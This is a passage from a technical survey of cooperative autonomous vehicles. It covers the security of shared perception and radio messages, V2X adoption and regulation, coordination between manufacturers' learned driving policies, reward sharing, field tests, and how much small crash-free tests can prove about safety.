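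False perception features are a harder problem, because a small change to one car's feature map can distort the combined result. Yu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) on V2X-Sim, a dataset of lidar scans from several vehicles. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 80.73 with five cooperating vehicles. It fell to 17.02 when two vehicles sent manipulated features, below the 56.35 that one vehicle reached alone.

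One defence compares the objects detected in each frame with those in the previous frame. The similarity between frames was about 0.8 normally and rarely above 0.3 under attack. In each frame, the receiver divides the vehicles into two groups, runs detection on each group's features and records which groups pass the comparison. After several frames, it excludes the vehicles that have never been in a passing group. This method doesn't assume that most vehicles are honest or that the receiver's own data are sound.

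Excluding the manipulated vehicles raised precision to 68.93, about halfway between the results for driving alone and full cooperation. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because the receiver loses the excluded vehicles' views. With five vehicles, the method needed an average of 2.5 extra detection runs per frame, compared with about 7 for two earlier defences, and identified the manipulated vehicles within about four frames. Identification took about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames with 20, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

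The method also assumes that the first frame is correct, and it may miss small changes. If a vehicle deleted one of ten detected cars, the similarity between frames would be 0.9, well within the normal range. *GCP* (2025) addresses subtle manipulation by comparing each message with both the receiver's own view and the movement in earlier frames. It reports precision gains of 5–8% over earlier defences under typical attacks, and up to 34.69% under one type.

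### Jamming

Jamming blocks messages by filling the channel with interference. Signatures cannot prevent this, because the receiver never gets a message to check. Jamming affects the policy like extreme packet loss. Ordinary losses usually affect some links at some moments, while jamming can block messages from every neighbour for as long as it lasts. A car can recognise jamming when messages from all its neighbours stop at once on a busy channel. Messages sent through the cellular network may still arrive.

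Gao and colleagues simulated lost connections by randomly dropping parts of messages or all communication between some pairs of cars. Even though some messages got through, the cars had 1.49 vehicle collisions, compared with 1.04 for cars driving alone. Their overall driving score was also higher, so a policy that relies on partial information can make progress and still crash more often. A car that suspects jamming should therefore switch from the cooperative policy to its fallback controller.

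At a junction where cars need explicit grants to enter, jamming should cause delays rather than collisions.

### The time that checking takes

Every check adds delay or rejects some honest messages. If a car trusted a new neighbour only after three consistent messages, then at ten messages a second it would wait 200 ms after the first and travel 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. With 600 ms between messages, as in dense traffic, it would wait 1.2 seconds. Rejecting an honest message has the same effect as losing it. If a link independently lost 10% of messages and a check wrongly rejected 6% of the rest, runs of three missing messages would be about three and a half times as common as without the check.

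How thoroughly a car checks a message can depend on what it would do in response. The two-stage braking system that Zimmermann and colleagues tested already applies this principle to unconfirmed warnings. A car should have a valid signature, a plausible history and, where possible, a second source before it relies on a message to enter a junction or close a gap. Repeated false warnings could still slow traffic, as the shorter routes in Gao and colleagues' test suggest.

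## Human drivers and policies from other manufacturers

Most cars on the road today send no messages, so a car using a cooperative policy will share the road with human-driven vehicles for years. Any other connected autonomous vehicle it encounters may use a policy trained by a different company.

### How many vehicles can talk

In the first half of 2026, Chinese buyers received 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X radios, up 13.63% on a year earlier, according to the newspaper National Business Daily (范, 2026, *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*). These made up 4.03% of new cars.

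Two vehicles can exchange messages directly only if both have a radio. If a share $p$ of vehicles has a radio and vehicles meet at random, the chance that both vehicles have one when two meet is $p^2$. The chance that all four cars at a junction have one is $p^4$.

| Share with a radio | Both of two vehicles | All of four vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 4.03% | 0.16% (1 in 616) | 1 in 379,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
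| 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |

The first row overstates current adoption, because 4.03% is the share of new cars and most cars on the road are older. People also drive nearly all of these cars, so the radio can broadcast position and speed but little about what the driver intends.

Equipped vehicles do not meet at random, however. If all of them were in regions with a fifth of the country's traffic, they would make up about 20% of traffic there, and would meet each other five times as often as if they were spread evenly across the country. Incompatible radios reduce the share of meetings in which both cars can communicate. If 10% of cars had a radio, but half of those used ITS-G5 and half C-V2X, the two cars could communicate in only 0.5% of meetings, instead of 1%.

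An RSU that detects vehicles with its own sensors needs only one equipped car, so its benefit grows with $p$ instead of $p^2$. At $p = 4.03\%$, an equipped car gets a useful message about a hidden car roughly 25 times as often at a junction with such an RSU as at a junction without one. According to 范, China had more than 11,000 intelligent roadside units by early 2026.

### What governments require

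China's national standards for C-V2X are only recommendations, and 范 reports that some manufacturers are unwilling to pay for a feature that does less to sell cars than a large screen. A draft standard that the transport ministry published for comment in July 2026 would require a factory-fitted LTE-V2X terminal in every new commercial bus, lorry and tractor-trailer, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that a working group has begun work on a compulsory standard for vehicles in general.

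China's new-car assessment programme provides a milder incentive. Its 2027 edition tightens three C-V2X tests and adds three more. The scenarios include a crossing car hidden by an obstacle.

On 3 August 2026, India's road ministry proposed introducing V2V in phases, as IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026) reported. The draft would amend the Central Motor Vehicles Rules of 1989, according to NDTV's *How New Vehicles Will Get Crash Warnings With V2V Technology From 2028*. The response from the industry association 5GAA (2026) describes a voluntary stage from 1 October 2027 and a mandate from 1 October 2028, covering two- and three-wheelers as well as passenger and goods vehicles. The mandate depends on an unfinished technical standard, AIS-230. 5GAA supports the first milestone but wants the mandate phased in, possibly with separate dates for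 newly approved models and for all new vehicles.

Even a firm mandate would take effect slowly. If new vehicles replaced 6% of the fleet each year, 30% of vehicles would have the radio after five years, and 9% of random encounters would be between two equipped vehicles. The share of such encounters would reach half after about twelve years. India's growing fleet could reach that point sooner.

In January 2017 the US regulator NHTSA proposed requiring V2V in all new light vehicles, based on DSRC but allowing other technologies. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023, citing a new V2V protocol and the FCC's decision on the radio band. The national deployment plan that USDOT published in 2024 sets goals but does not imply a mandate or dedicated federal funding.

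范 reports that European rules allow either ITS-G5 or C-V2X radios, but that Audi, Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Volkswagen have chosen to move to C-V2X. Volkswagen has already sold many cars with ITS-G5, so both kinds of radio could be in use on European roads for as long as those cars last.

### Driving among vehicles that send nothing

A CAV has to infer an HV's intention from its motion. Suppose a driver approaches a junction at 50 km/h and normally brakes at 3 m/s². To stop at the line, the driver starts braking about 32 metres before it. Until then, a car that will stop moves exactly like one that will not. At 50 km/h, that point is about 2.3 seconds from the line, whereas a message sent at 55 metres would have announced the plan four seconds before the line. Learned predictors such as the one in SIGN-MAPPO use earlier clues in the recorded motion, but they can't help if the motion contains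 none.

Policies allow for the remaining uncertainty by keeping larger margins. At Xu and colleagues' roundabout, CAVs accepted gaps of 1.39 seconds among themselves, while human drivers accepted gaps of 3.89 seconds. If 600 vehicles an hour arrive at random, 79% of the gaps between them are longer than 1.39 seconds and 52% are longer than 3.89. A CAV that uses the human gap in front of HVs therefore loses about a third of its chances to enter. Platoons also lose their advantage, because a CAV directly behind an HV has to return to the longer headway of ordinary cruise control.

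Hearing no message is also weak evidence that the road is clear. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a car is approaching behind the lorry. If 4% of cars have radios, hearing nothing lowers that chance only to 19%. If 90% have radios and the chance of reception is 95%, it falls to 3.5%, which is still much too high to cross at full speed. The receiving car therefore has to slow down before the corner in either case, unless an RSU with a view of the other road confirms that it is clear. At low uptake, messages can still warn a car to stop.

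CAVs can bring some benefits without messages from others. Dawei Wang, Weizi Li and colleagues showed this in 2023 in simulations of complex real junctions without traffic lights. Each CAV near the junction decides whether to stop or go, and a CAV that waits at the line also holds back the HVs behind it, as a traffic light would.

| Share of CAVs | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Congestion formed at 200 vehicles an hour |
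| 5% | No congestion at 700 vehicles an hour |
| Above 60% | Shorter average waits than with traffic lights |

People cope with more than 200 vehicles an hour at many junctions without lights, so the simulated drivers probably jammed too easily. That would make the first 5% of CAVs look more useful than they would be in real traffic. The problem affects the 60% figure less because that comparison is with traffic lights. Raphael Stern and colleagues found a similar effect with real cars in 2018. On a circular track with about 20 vehicles, one automated car damped the stop-and-go waves that human drivers produced.

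Simulated drivers also do not learn, whereas real drivers may notice that CAVs always brake for them and start to cut in more often. Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians would respond in a similar way, by stepping into the road. A policy trained only with fixed driver models would then face people whose behavior had changed because of the policy, and the change would come gradually, after testing had ended.

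### Private conventions

CAVs from two manufacturers can fail to coordinate even with perfect radios. Suppose companies X and Y each train a fleet at a simulated junction without signs, where two cars arrive at the same moment, one on the other's left. Training rewards any rule that lets them cross in turn. X's cars happen to learn that the car on the right goes first, and Y's learn that the car on the left does.

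| Car on the left | Car on the right | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | The right-hand car goes first |
| Y | Y | The left-hand car goes first |
| X | Y | Both yield |
| Y | X | Both go |

When two crossing rules earn the same reward, the few crossings that happen to succeed early in training decide which rule the cars learn, and each car then adapts to others that already follow it. The convention spreads faster when all the cars share one policy network, as they usually do in MAPPO studies. Each company's cars have a perfect record in its own tests, but if five companies each settled on one of the two rules by chance, they would all agree only one time in 16.

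In 2020, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Pairs of agents from the same training run scored about 24 points out of 25. When agents came from separate runs of the same algorithm, the score fell to about 2.5 because the agents in each run had invented private codes for their hints.

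Traffic law already settles some of the cases that such codes would cover. In much of continental Europe, the car on the right has priority at an unmarked junction, so a company can build that rule into its policy. The law is much less specific about how early to open a gap for a merging car, or how long to wait before taking a gap that someone has opened.

Standard message formats don't remove the problem either, because two policies can interpret the same field differently. In SIGN-MAPPO, "Go" is only a request, which the conflict check often rejects. A car from another company might treat "Go" as a firm plan and stop for it every time. Learned vectors are worse because other manufacturers' cars cannot interpret them at all.

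Software updates also expose cars to unfamiliar policies within a single manufacturer's fleet. If 70% of the fleet runs the new version of a policy and 30% the old one, and cars meet at random, 42% of encounters between two cars in the fleet involve different versions.

### Learning to work with strangers

Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. Hu and colleagues' solution, called other-play, makes private conventions useless during training. It uses symmetries, which are changes of labelling that leave the task the same. At the symmetrical junction, the training program would randomly show one car a mirror image of the scene. A rule based on left and right would then fail half the time, so the policy would have to use something both cars see in the same way, such as which car is closer to the line. In Hanabi, other-play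 combined with a further training change raised the score to about 22 when agents from separate training runs played together. On a road where the law gives priority to the right, the mirror image is no longer equivalent, and including it in training would teach the policy to ignore the law.

Another approach is to train with many different partners, so that the policy can't rely on any single convention. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey of driving research, Huawei's driving simulator SMARTS offers a varied collection of driving agents for this purpose. The collection still has to include behaviour like that of the unfamiliar vehicles the car will meet.

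Ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues set out as a research challenge in 2010, requires an agent to adapt to unknown teammates while working with them. A common method is to keep a list of possible partner types and update their probabilities from what the partner does. Suppose a car starts with equal probabilities that the car on its left will yield or go. A car that will yield has visibly slowed by the time it is 30 metres away 90% of the time, and one that will go has slowed for some other reason 20% of the time. If the other car has slowed, the probability that it will yield rises to 82%. If it hasn't, the probability falls to 11%.

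Inferring another car's intent from its motion works when one car infers and the other simply drives. If both cars slow a little to watch each other, each sees the other slowing, concludes that it will probably yield, and goes. Inference therefore needs the same safeguard as a learned priority rule, either an explicit grant of priority or a filter that can still stop the car.

There is good evidence that driving policies can handle some drivers they did not train with. In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple reported on a policy that learned entirely by driving among copies of itself, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The copies had different reward weights, so they drove in different styles. The policy then achieved the best results on three outside benchmarks, including tests in recorded human traffic, without having trained on any human data. Ordinary driving leaves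 less room for private conventions than Hanabi does, because a car's motion shows much of what it is doing. But these cars exchanged no messages, and a driver replayed from a recording cannot respond to an offer or misread one. The result is therefore encouraging for driving among people, but it is weaker evidence that cars from two companies could negotiate a merge.

Pairing policies from separate training runs would test how much they rely on conventions specific to their own run. Five runs with different random seeds give 25 combinations of a left-hand and a right-hand car, and 20 of these pair policies from different runs. The gap between the scores of those 20 and the other five measures this reliance. The test needs no new training if a study has already repeated its training several times, as Parada and colleagues did with IntNet.

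### Who pays for giving way

Cars that can interpret each other's messages may still have different objectives. Suppose car A needs to merge and car B can open a gap, which would save A 6 seconds and delay B by 2. A policy that maximises the total time saved would make B give way, for a net saving of 4 seconds, but B's passenger would arrive later and get nothing in return.

Driving research has usually taken the other side. The survey by Zhang and colleagues warns that most reinforcement learning for automated driving takes the viewpoint of one vehicle, which can lead to self-centred and possibly aggressive driving. Mixed rewards lie in between, and their effect depends heavily on the formula. COIN, by a different team of Zhang and colleagues, adds the average reward of all $N$ active vehicles to each car's own. Counting only time, and leaving discounting aside, a car that gives up $c$ seconds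 so that others gain $b$ improves its objective only if

$$b > (N+1)\,c$$

When A and B are the only cars on the road, giving way and not giving way score the same. With 20 cars, B would give up its 2 seconds only if the others gained more than 42 seconds.

In CoPO, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues compare with theirs, each car weights its own reward by $\cos\varphi$ and the average reward of its neighbours by $\sin\varphi$. An angle of 45 degrees gives the two rewards equal weight. With A as the only neighbour, B gives way if $\tan\varphi > 2/6$, or above about 18 degrees. Training adjusts $\varphi$ to improve the result for everyone. This is uncontroversial in training, but on the road the angle determines how much time a company's customers lose for the benefit of other companies' customers.

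### Sharing the gain by Shapley value

Songyang Han, Fei Miao and colleagues proposed in 2022 to make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested cars by redistributing the total reward. They use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that pays each member its average contribution over every order in which the group could form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

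Here $N$ is the set of $n$ cars, $S$ is any group without car $i$, and $v(S)$ is the total that group $S$ can achieve by cooperating. For A and B, $v$ is 4 when they cooperate and 0 for either car alone, so each receives 2. A transfers 4 of its 6 seconds' worth of reward to B, which turns B's loss of 2 into a gain of 2.

Han and colleagues prove that no group of cars could do better by leaving under this division if the game is convex, meaning that a car adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Their simulated CAVs also earned a higher total reward than those trained with several earlier methods.

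A simple merge can break the convexity condition. Suppose A needs a gap to merge, and either B or C could open it alone. Any group that contains A and at least one helper is worth 4. The Shapley value gives A about 2.67 and the two helpers about 0.67 each. A and B together then receive 3.33, although they could have 4 by leaving C out. C's offer is worth little because B can replace it, so a rule that gives C a share encourages A and B to make a separate deal.

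The larger difficulty is that this reward exists only in training. It can teach B's policy to open the gap, but B's passenger still arrives 2 seconds later and gets nothing in return unless the vehicles exchange something of value on the road.

### What a manufacturer would accept

One option is for cars to return favours. If each car merges as often as it drives on the main road, the average result per meeting is as follows.

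| Your car | The other car gives way | The other car never gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | +2 s | −1 s |
| Never gives way | +3 s | 0 s |

Companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone does better if all cars give way, but a company saves another second per encounter if its cars never do, whatever other companies choose. Customers may also push companies towards cars that don't give way. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found in 2016 that people approved of automated cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected them. Losing two seconds is a far smaller sacrifice, though, and many drivers already accept it every day.

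The dilemma disappears if a car can tell which other cars give way. A car that opens gaps only for others with the same rule gains 2 seconds whenever it meets one and loses nothing otherwise, so it benefits from cooperating even when few cars follow the rule. A permission in a car's certificate could show that it follows the rule. An authority could issue this permission only to cars whose policies had passed a test of giving way, and revoke it from cars that broke the rule.

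A company would probably also want a limit on the delay for its own passengers. Lawyers and engineers can check a rule such as "give way if this car loses at most 3 seconds and the other car saves at least twice as much time as this car loses". The angle $\varphi$ inside a trained network is much harder to agree on, and nobody outside the company could verify it. Regulators could make bargaining unnecessary by writing a rule like the first into traffic law, as they already do with priority at junctions.

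### The same mistake everywhere

If every car ran the same policy, private conventions would do no harm, but the cars would also share the policy's faults. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Both had wrongly predicted the movement of the pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. Waymo then recalled the software to correct the error.

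Shared faults matter most when two cars rely on each other as a backup. Suppose each car at a junction misjudges a situation with probability $q$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong at once is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q\,(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 1% and independent errors, the chance that both cars err is one in 10,000. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to about one in 330. The cars' safety filters would not help much if they shared a wrong assumption, such as a limit on how hard other vehicles can brake.

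When many cars respond to an event in the same way, they can cause trouble even if each car's decision is reasonable. During a power cut in December 2025 that put out traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo's cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and cars stopped in the road. Cooperating cars could similarly overload a radio channel if one event made them all send proposals at once.

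Variety between manufacturers limits such failures, but it also requires cars to coordinate with others whose policies they did not train with. Manufacturers can keep this variety and still coordinate their cars by standardising who goes first and what a grant commits a car to, while developing their own perception and planning.

Releasing an update to a few cars first helps catch errors before they spread. If a new version caused one extra crash per million kilometres, a trial with 1,000 cars driving 300 km a day would have a 95% chance of producing at least one within ten days. However, in a trial covering 1% of the fleet, only about one in 100 of the fleet cars that an updated car meets would also be updated. A fault that appears only when two updated cars negotiate would therefore be about 100 times rarer per kilometre in the trial than after the full release, so engineers would have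 to look for it in simulation or on a test track.

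## What tests have shown and how much they prove

More realistic tests tend to produce fewer results. Engineers can stage a meeting between two cooperating cars thousands of times in a simulator but only a few dozen times on a test track, and on a public road they may wait months for one to happen. The table lists the usual settings from least to most realistic.

| Setting | What is real | What it leaves out |
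|---|---|---|
| Traffic simulator, such as SUMO | The road layout and sometimes measured traffic flows | Sensors, tyre grip and usually the radio channel |
| Driving simulator, such as CARLA | The driving software, which works from simulated sensor data | Real drivers, sensor faults and usually the radio channel |
| Driving joined to a network simulator | The radio's access rules and message sizes | Real buildings, antennas and device software |
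| Scale models | Motion, sensors, computers and a radio link | Road speeds, crowded channels and human drivers |
| Test track | Full-size cars, tyres and brakes | Dense traffic and behaviour that nobody planned |
| Public road | Whatever happens during the test | Staged danger, and a record of what would have happened otherwise |

### Simulators and recorded data

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) represent human drivers in simulation with the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the speed difference to the next car. The model is mathematically collision-free, so crashes occur only because the simulator advances in time steps and mixes vehicles that drive differently. Drivers in such a simulation are never distracted, so its collision rate leaves out much of what makes human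 traffic dangerous.

Simulated traffic can also be unlike any real traffic. *Z-Merge* (2025) tested its merging policies in MOSAIC, a framework that can couple traffic and network simulators. The main road carried 3,600 vehicles per lane per hour, about 50% more than a motorway lane can carry with human drivers. Automated vehicles made up 60% of the traffic.

Studies also count collisions in different ways. *Z-Merge* reports the share of automated vehicles that collide, whereas Fan and colleagues report the share of all vehicles. IntNet's figures are the share of episodes with a collision, and BH-CBF's are collisions per kilometre. If two of 90 vehicles collided in every episode, the collision rate would be 2.2% of vehicles and 100% of episodes.

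Recorded data come from real sensors and real drivers, but those drivers cannot respond to a new plan. In the planning half of the competition that Hao and colleagues organised, teams used camera images from a car and a roadside unit to predict the car's path over the next five seconds. Half of the score depended on how closely the prediction matched the recorded path, and the other half on collisions and on leaving the road. If a team's plan would have forced another car to brake, that car still drove on as recorded. The competition did not test bad weather, poor light or failing sensors.

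### Scale models and test tracks

The hardware tests of RSR-RSMARL, the learned policy with a safety filter, used a nearly empty radio channel. In the revised version of *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) measured a latency of 10 to 20 ms on their Wi-Fi link and give 50 to 200 ms for production V2X networks. They trained with longer random delays to cover the difference, but the hardware tests did not include those delays.

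If a one-tenth-scale car brakes and corners with the same acceleration as a full-size one, it completes each manoeuvre in about a third of the time, because times shrink by the square root of ten. A 20 ms delay then affects the model about as much as 63 ms would affect a full-size car, and a model speed of 1 m/s corresponds to 11 km/h. The tested delays were therefore more demanding than they look, but the speeds were still very low.

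*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) demonstrates small cars crossing a junction without traffic lights or stopping. It presents the result as evidence of feasibility, which is appropriate because a demonstration can show that perception, control and radio run together, but not how often they fail.

*Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) tested a real car among simulated traffic at a closed site in South Carolina. An on-board computer generated the surrounding vehicles and traffic lights. This is safe because the car cannot hit a simulated vehicle, but simulated vehicles do not compete for a real radio channel. Each condition had two runs, one in each direction, because slope and weather alone changed fuel economy by 2–3%. Two runs are enough to measure fuel use but far too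 few to measure crashes.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of learned speed control took place near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and industry partners, wanted to smooth stop-and-go waves in the morning rush hour. The test built on the ring-track experiment by Stern's team, *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes the three years of preparation. A trained driver steered each car, and automation controlled only the speed.

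The control system had two layers, a central speed planner and a controller in each car, as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also describes. Jang and colleagues trained their controller as a single agent that adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control. The cars exchanged messages with a central server but not with each other.

The server's traffic data were about three minutes old and averaged over road segments of 500 to 800 metres. Stop-and-go waves travel backwards along a motorway at roughly 15 to 20 km/h, so a wave moves up to a kilometre in three minutes. The data could therefore show that traffic was slow ahead, but not where the next wave was. Such a delay would make a platoon impossible, but it was tolerable here because cruise control kept the gap using the car's own sensors, and a hand-written limit kept the commanded speed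 between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average.

The communication failures during the week came from software, not the radio. On Wednesday, the first day most of the fleet used the learned controller, the server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday it answered slowly or not at all because one database query had grown too large. The team stored the query's results in advance, and on Friday all 100 cars ran without a recorded problem.

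The cars' effect on traffic is harder to judge, because Jang and colleagues could not know how traffic would have flowed without them, and traffic differs too much between days for a direct comparison. They instead compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Speeds and fuel use varied less close behind one. On Friday, their measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.23 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. This is encouraging, but vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly, so part of the difference may come from where the controlled cars were rather than how they drove. The 9% improvement in fuel economy comes from simulation.

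### Learned speed limits on the same road

A learned multi-agent policy has controlled part of the same motorway since March 2024, but its agents are road signs, not vehicles. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles, each of which sets a speed limit between 30 and 70 mph every 30 seconds. The sign furthest downstream sets its limit first, and each following sign receives that limit together with local traffic measurements averaged over 90 seconds. The team trained eight agents with MAPPO in a simulator and gave all 67 signs the same policy.

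The policy ran on live data for about two months without controlling any signs, which let the team find mistakes that simulation had missed. Hand-written rules stayed in place after that. One removes any choice more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream, and others keep posted limits close to the actual traffic speed. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy acts without correction up to 98% of the time. That figure leaves out gantries with lower maximum limits and does not count the first rule as a correction. It falls to 86.5% in the eastbound rush hour.

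The deployment also shows that an evaluation can easily overstate how well a system works. When the team evaluated the signs with the same roadside radar that controlled them, the signs correctly warned of slow traffic 98.0% of the time. When the team used cameras that tracked individual vehicles, the figure was 88.6%, so the radar data did not show most of the missed warnings. The learned policy still did clearly better than the earlier rule-based system, which reached 74.4%.

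The evidence on crashes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs started with the year after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a month when the signs lowered the limit, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Crashes a month at other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |

The reported 26% reduction adds the two changes together. Dividing one by the other gives a reduction of about 24%. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 41%, so the signs probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The learned policy can't account for most of the reduction, because it controlled the signs for only about the last 15 weeks of that year. The rule-based system controlled them before then.

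### Vehicles that did negotiate

Trucks and cars have cooperated directly by radio on real roads, but with hand-written controllers. In 2018 and 2019, the truck maker MAN, the logistics company DB Schenker and Fresenius University ran two-truck platoons between Munich and Nuremberg. The trucks drove about 35,000 km in ordinary traffic with gaps of about 15 to 20 metres. They used 3–4% less fuel, and the drivers had to intervene about once every 2,000 km.

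The 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge came closer to negotiation between independently designed vehicles. On a closed motorway in the Netherlands, vehicles from different university teams merged two platoons into one and crossed a junction. The teams built their own controllers, but they all followed interaction rules that the organisers had written in advance. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) derives cooperation from game theory and includes a field test.

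No learned policy negotiated with another vehicle in any of these trials. CIRCLES used a learned policy without negotiation, the signs coordinate only with each other, and the platoons and the challenge relied on fixed rules. The closest evidence for learned negotiation between vehicles still comes from simulation and one-tenth-scale cars.

### What zero collisions can show

A test without a collision sets an upper limit on the true collision rate. If the rate per episode is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

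$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Test without a collision | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 episodes | 5.8% |
| 100 episodes | 3.0% |
| 1,000 episodes | 0.3% |
| 10,000 episodes | 0.03% |

Smith and colleagues report no collisions in 50 simulated episodes for the version trained with varying delays, though its true collision rate could still be as high as one episode in 17. The version trained with a fixed delay of two steps had two collisions. If the two versions were equally safe and the collisions happened in separate episodes, both collisions would involve the same version about half the time, so the test cannot show that one is safer. The policy without the safety filter had 42 collisions, which is enough to show that the filter matters.

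Small tests like these are common. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses 100 episodes per condition in one group of experiments and 1,000 in another. Even with no failures, tests of these sizes can show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3% and 0.3%, respectively.

The four vehicles that collided under SIGN-MAPPO, 0.10% of the total, could have been in only two crashes. If so, the 95% interval for the collision rate would run from about one vehicle in 8,000 to one in 280. A driver who crossed ten such junctions a day would crash about every 100 days at the measured rate, but the interval extends from every four weeks to every two years. The rival controller with no collisions in the same test could still have a collision rate of one vehicle in 1,350.

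### The human benchmark

Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, according to NHTSA, while vehicles drove about 3.2 trillion miles. The average crash involves a little under two vehicles, so a vehicle is in a recorded crash about once every 300,000 miles (480,000 km), or once every 22 years at 13,500 miles a year. If a vehicle crosses ten junctions a day, the human rate would be about one crash in 80,000 crossings, even if every crash happened at a junction. SIGN-MAPPO's measured rate is about 80 times as high.

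Data from Interstate 24 provide a second check, with about 42 crashes a month over roughly 4.7 million trips, or one crash for every 110,000 trips, some of them 17 miles long. Both figures miss small bumps because drivers do not always report them, whereas a simulator counts every contact. The simulated junction was also unusually hard, with heavy traffic, no traffic lights and some aggressive human drivers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would have done better there, but it does show that the 0.10% figure sounds much safer than it is.

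Showing that a policy crashes no more than once in 80,000 crossings would take about 240,000 crossings without a collision, or 2,700 episodes of 90 vehicles. Fan and colleagues ran 45. Each episode lasts at most ten simulated minutes, so 2,700 episodes would take no more than 450 hours of simulated traffic, which is feasible. Sample size is therefore the easiest weakness to fix in these studies. A harder one is that simulation only shows how a policy performs among simulated drivers.

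Road tests need to cover far more distance to measure crash risk. A hundred CIRCLES cars driving at 50 km/h for three hours on each of three mornings would cover at most 45,000 km. Human drivers would have about a 10% chance of even one recorded crash over that distance. Even if the German trucks had no crash in 35,000 km, that would only show that their crash rate was below about one per 12,000 km.

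Deaths are rarer still. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest a target of one death in ten million hours of operation. Showing that vehicles meet it from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at 50 km/h. A fleet of 1,000 cars running ten hours a day would need about eight years. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites a similar estimate of billions of kilometres by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. Testing cooperation would take even longer. If 10% of cars have radios, only 1% of random encounters are between two cars with radios, so a fleet collects evidence about cooperation roughly 100 times more slowly.

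Staged tests can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a driver runs the stop line in one crossing in 10,000. If a policy handles 300 staged cases without a crash, its crash rate in that situation is at most about 1%, so the situation adds at most about one crash per million crossings. The method requires a reliable estimate of how often the situation occurs on real roads, and staged cases as varied as real ones. It doesn't measure the risk from situations that nobody thought to stage.

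### What a safety case would need

Test driving by itself cannot prove safety before launch, so manufacturers combine tests with a written argument. UL 4600, a standard for automated products, calls this a safety case, a structured claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each part and checks that continue after launch. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software. Its list of communication faults includes loss, delay and information that reaches only some receivers. The last of these can let two cars rank the same requests differently. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a lorry that blocks a radio signal or a policy that handles old data badly.

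None of the three standards specifies how much delay or loss a cooperative car must tolerate, so the manufacturer has to state a range. For example, it could claim that its policy crosses junctions safely as long as the data on every relevant vehicle are at most 300 ms old. The car can check this condition while driving by measuring the age of its data. An average loss rate would be a poor basis for the claim because a link that loses 1% of its messages on average can still deliver nothing for 2.5 seconds.

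Tests need to cover the extremes of the range. A test with delays spread evenly between 0 and 300 ms gives little evidence of what happens when every record is 300 ms old, the junction is full and a driver brakes suddenly. The robustness tests of SIGN-MAPPO left out one such extreme, heavy degradation of status and intention messages together. Testing five data ages, five loss patterns and four traffic densities in every combination gives 100 conditions. Showing that the collision rate is at most one in 1,000 in each condition would take about 300,000 crossings in total without a collision.

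Outside the range, the car needs a fallback, and the safety case has to show that the car detects that it has left the range in time and can still reach a safe state from wherever it is. The car may also use the fallback often. In the earlier example, a car with 20 neighbours had at least one record older than 300 ms about 10% of the time. If all 20 were relevant, the car would spend about a tenth of its driving time in fallback, which would then need as much evidence as the policy itself.

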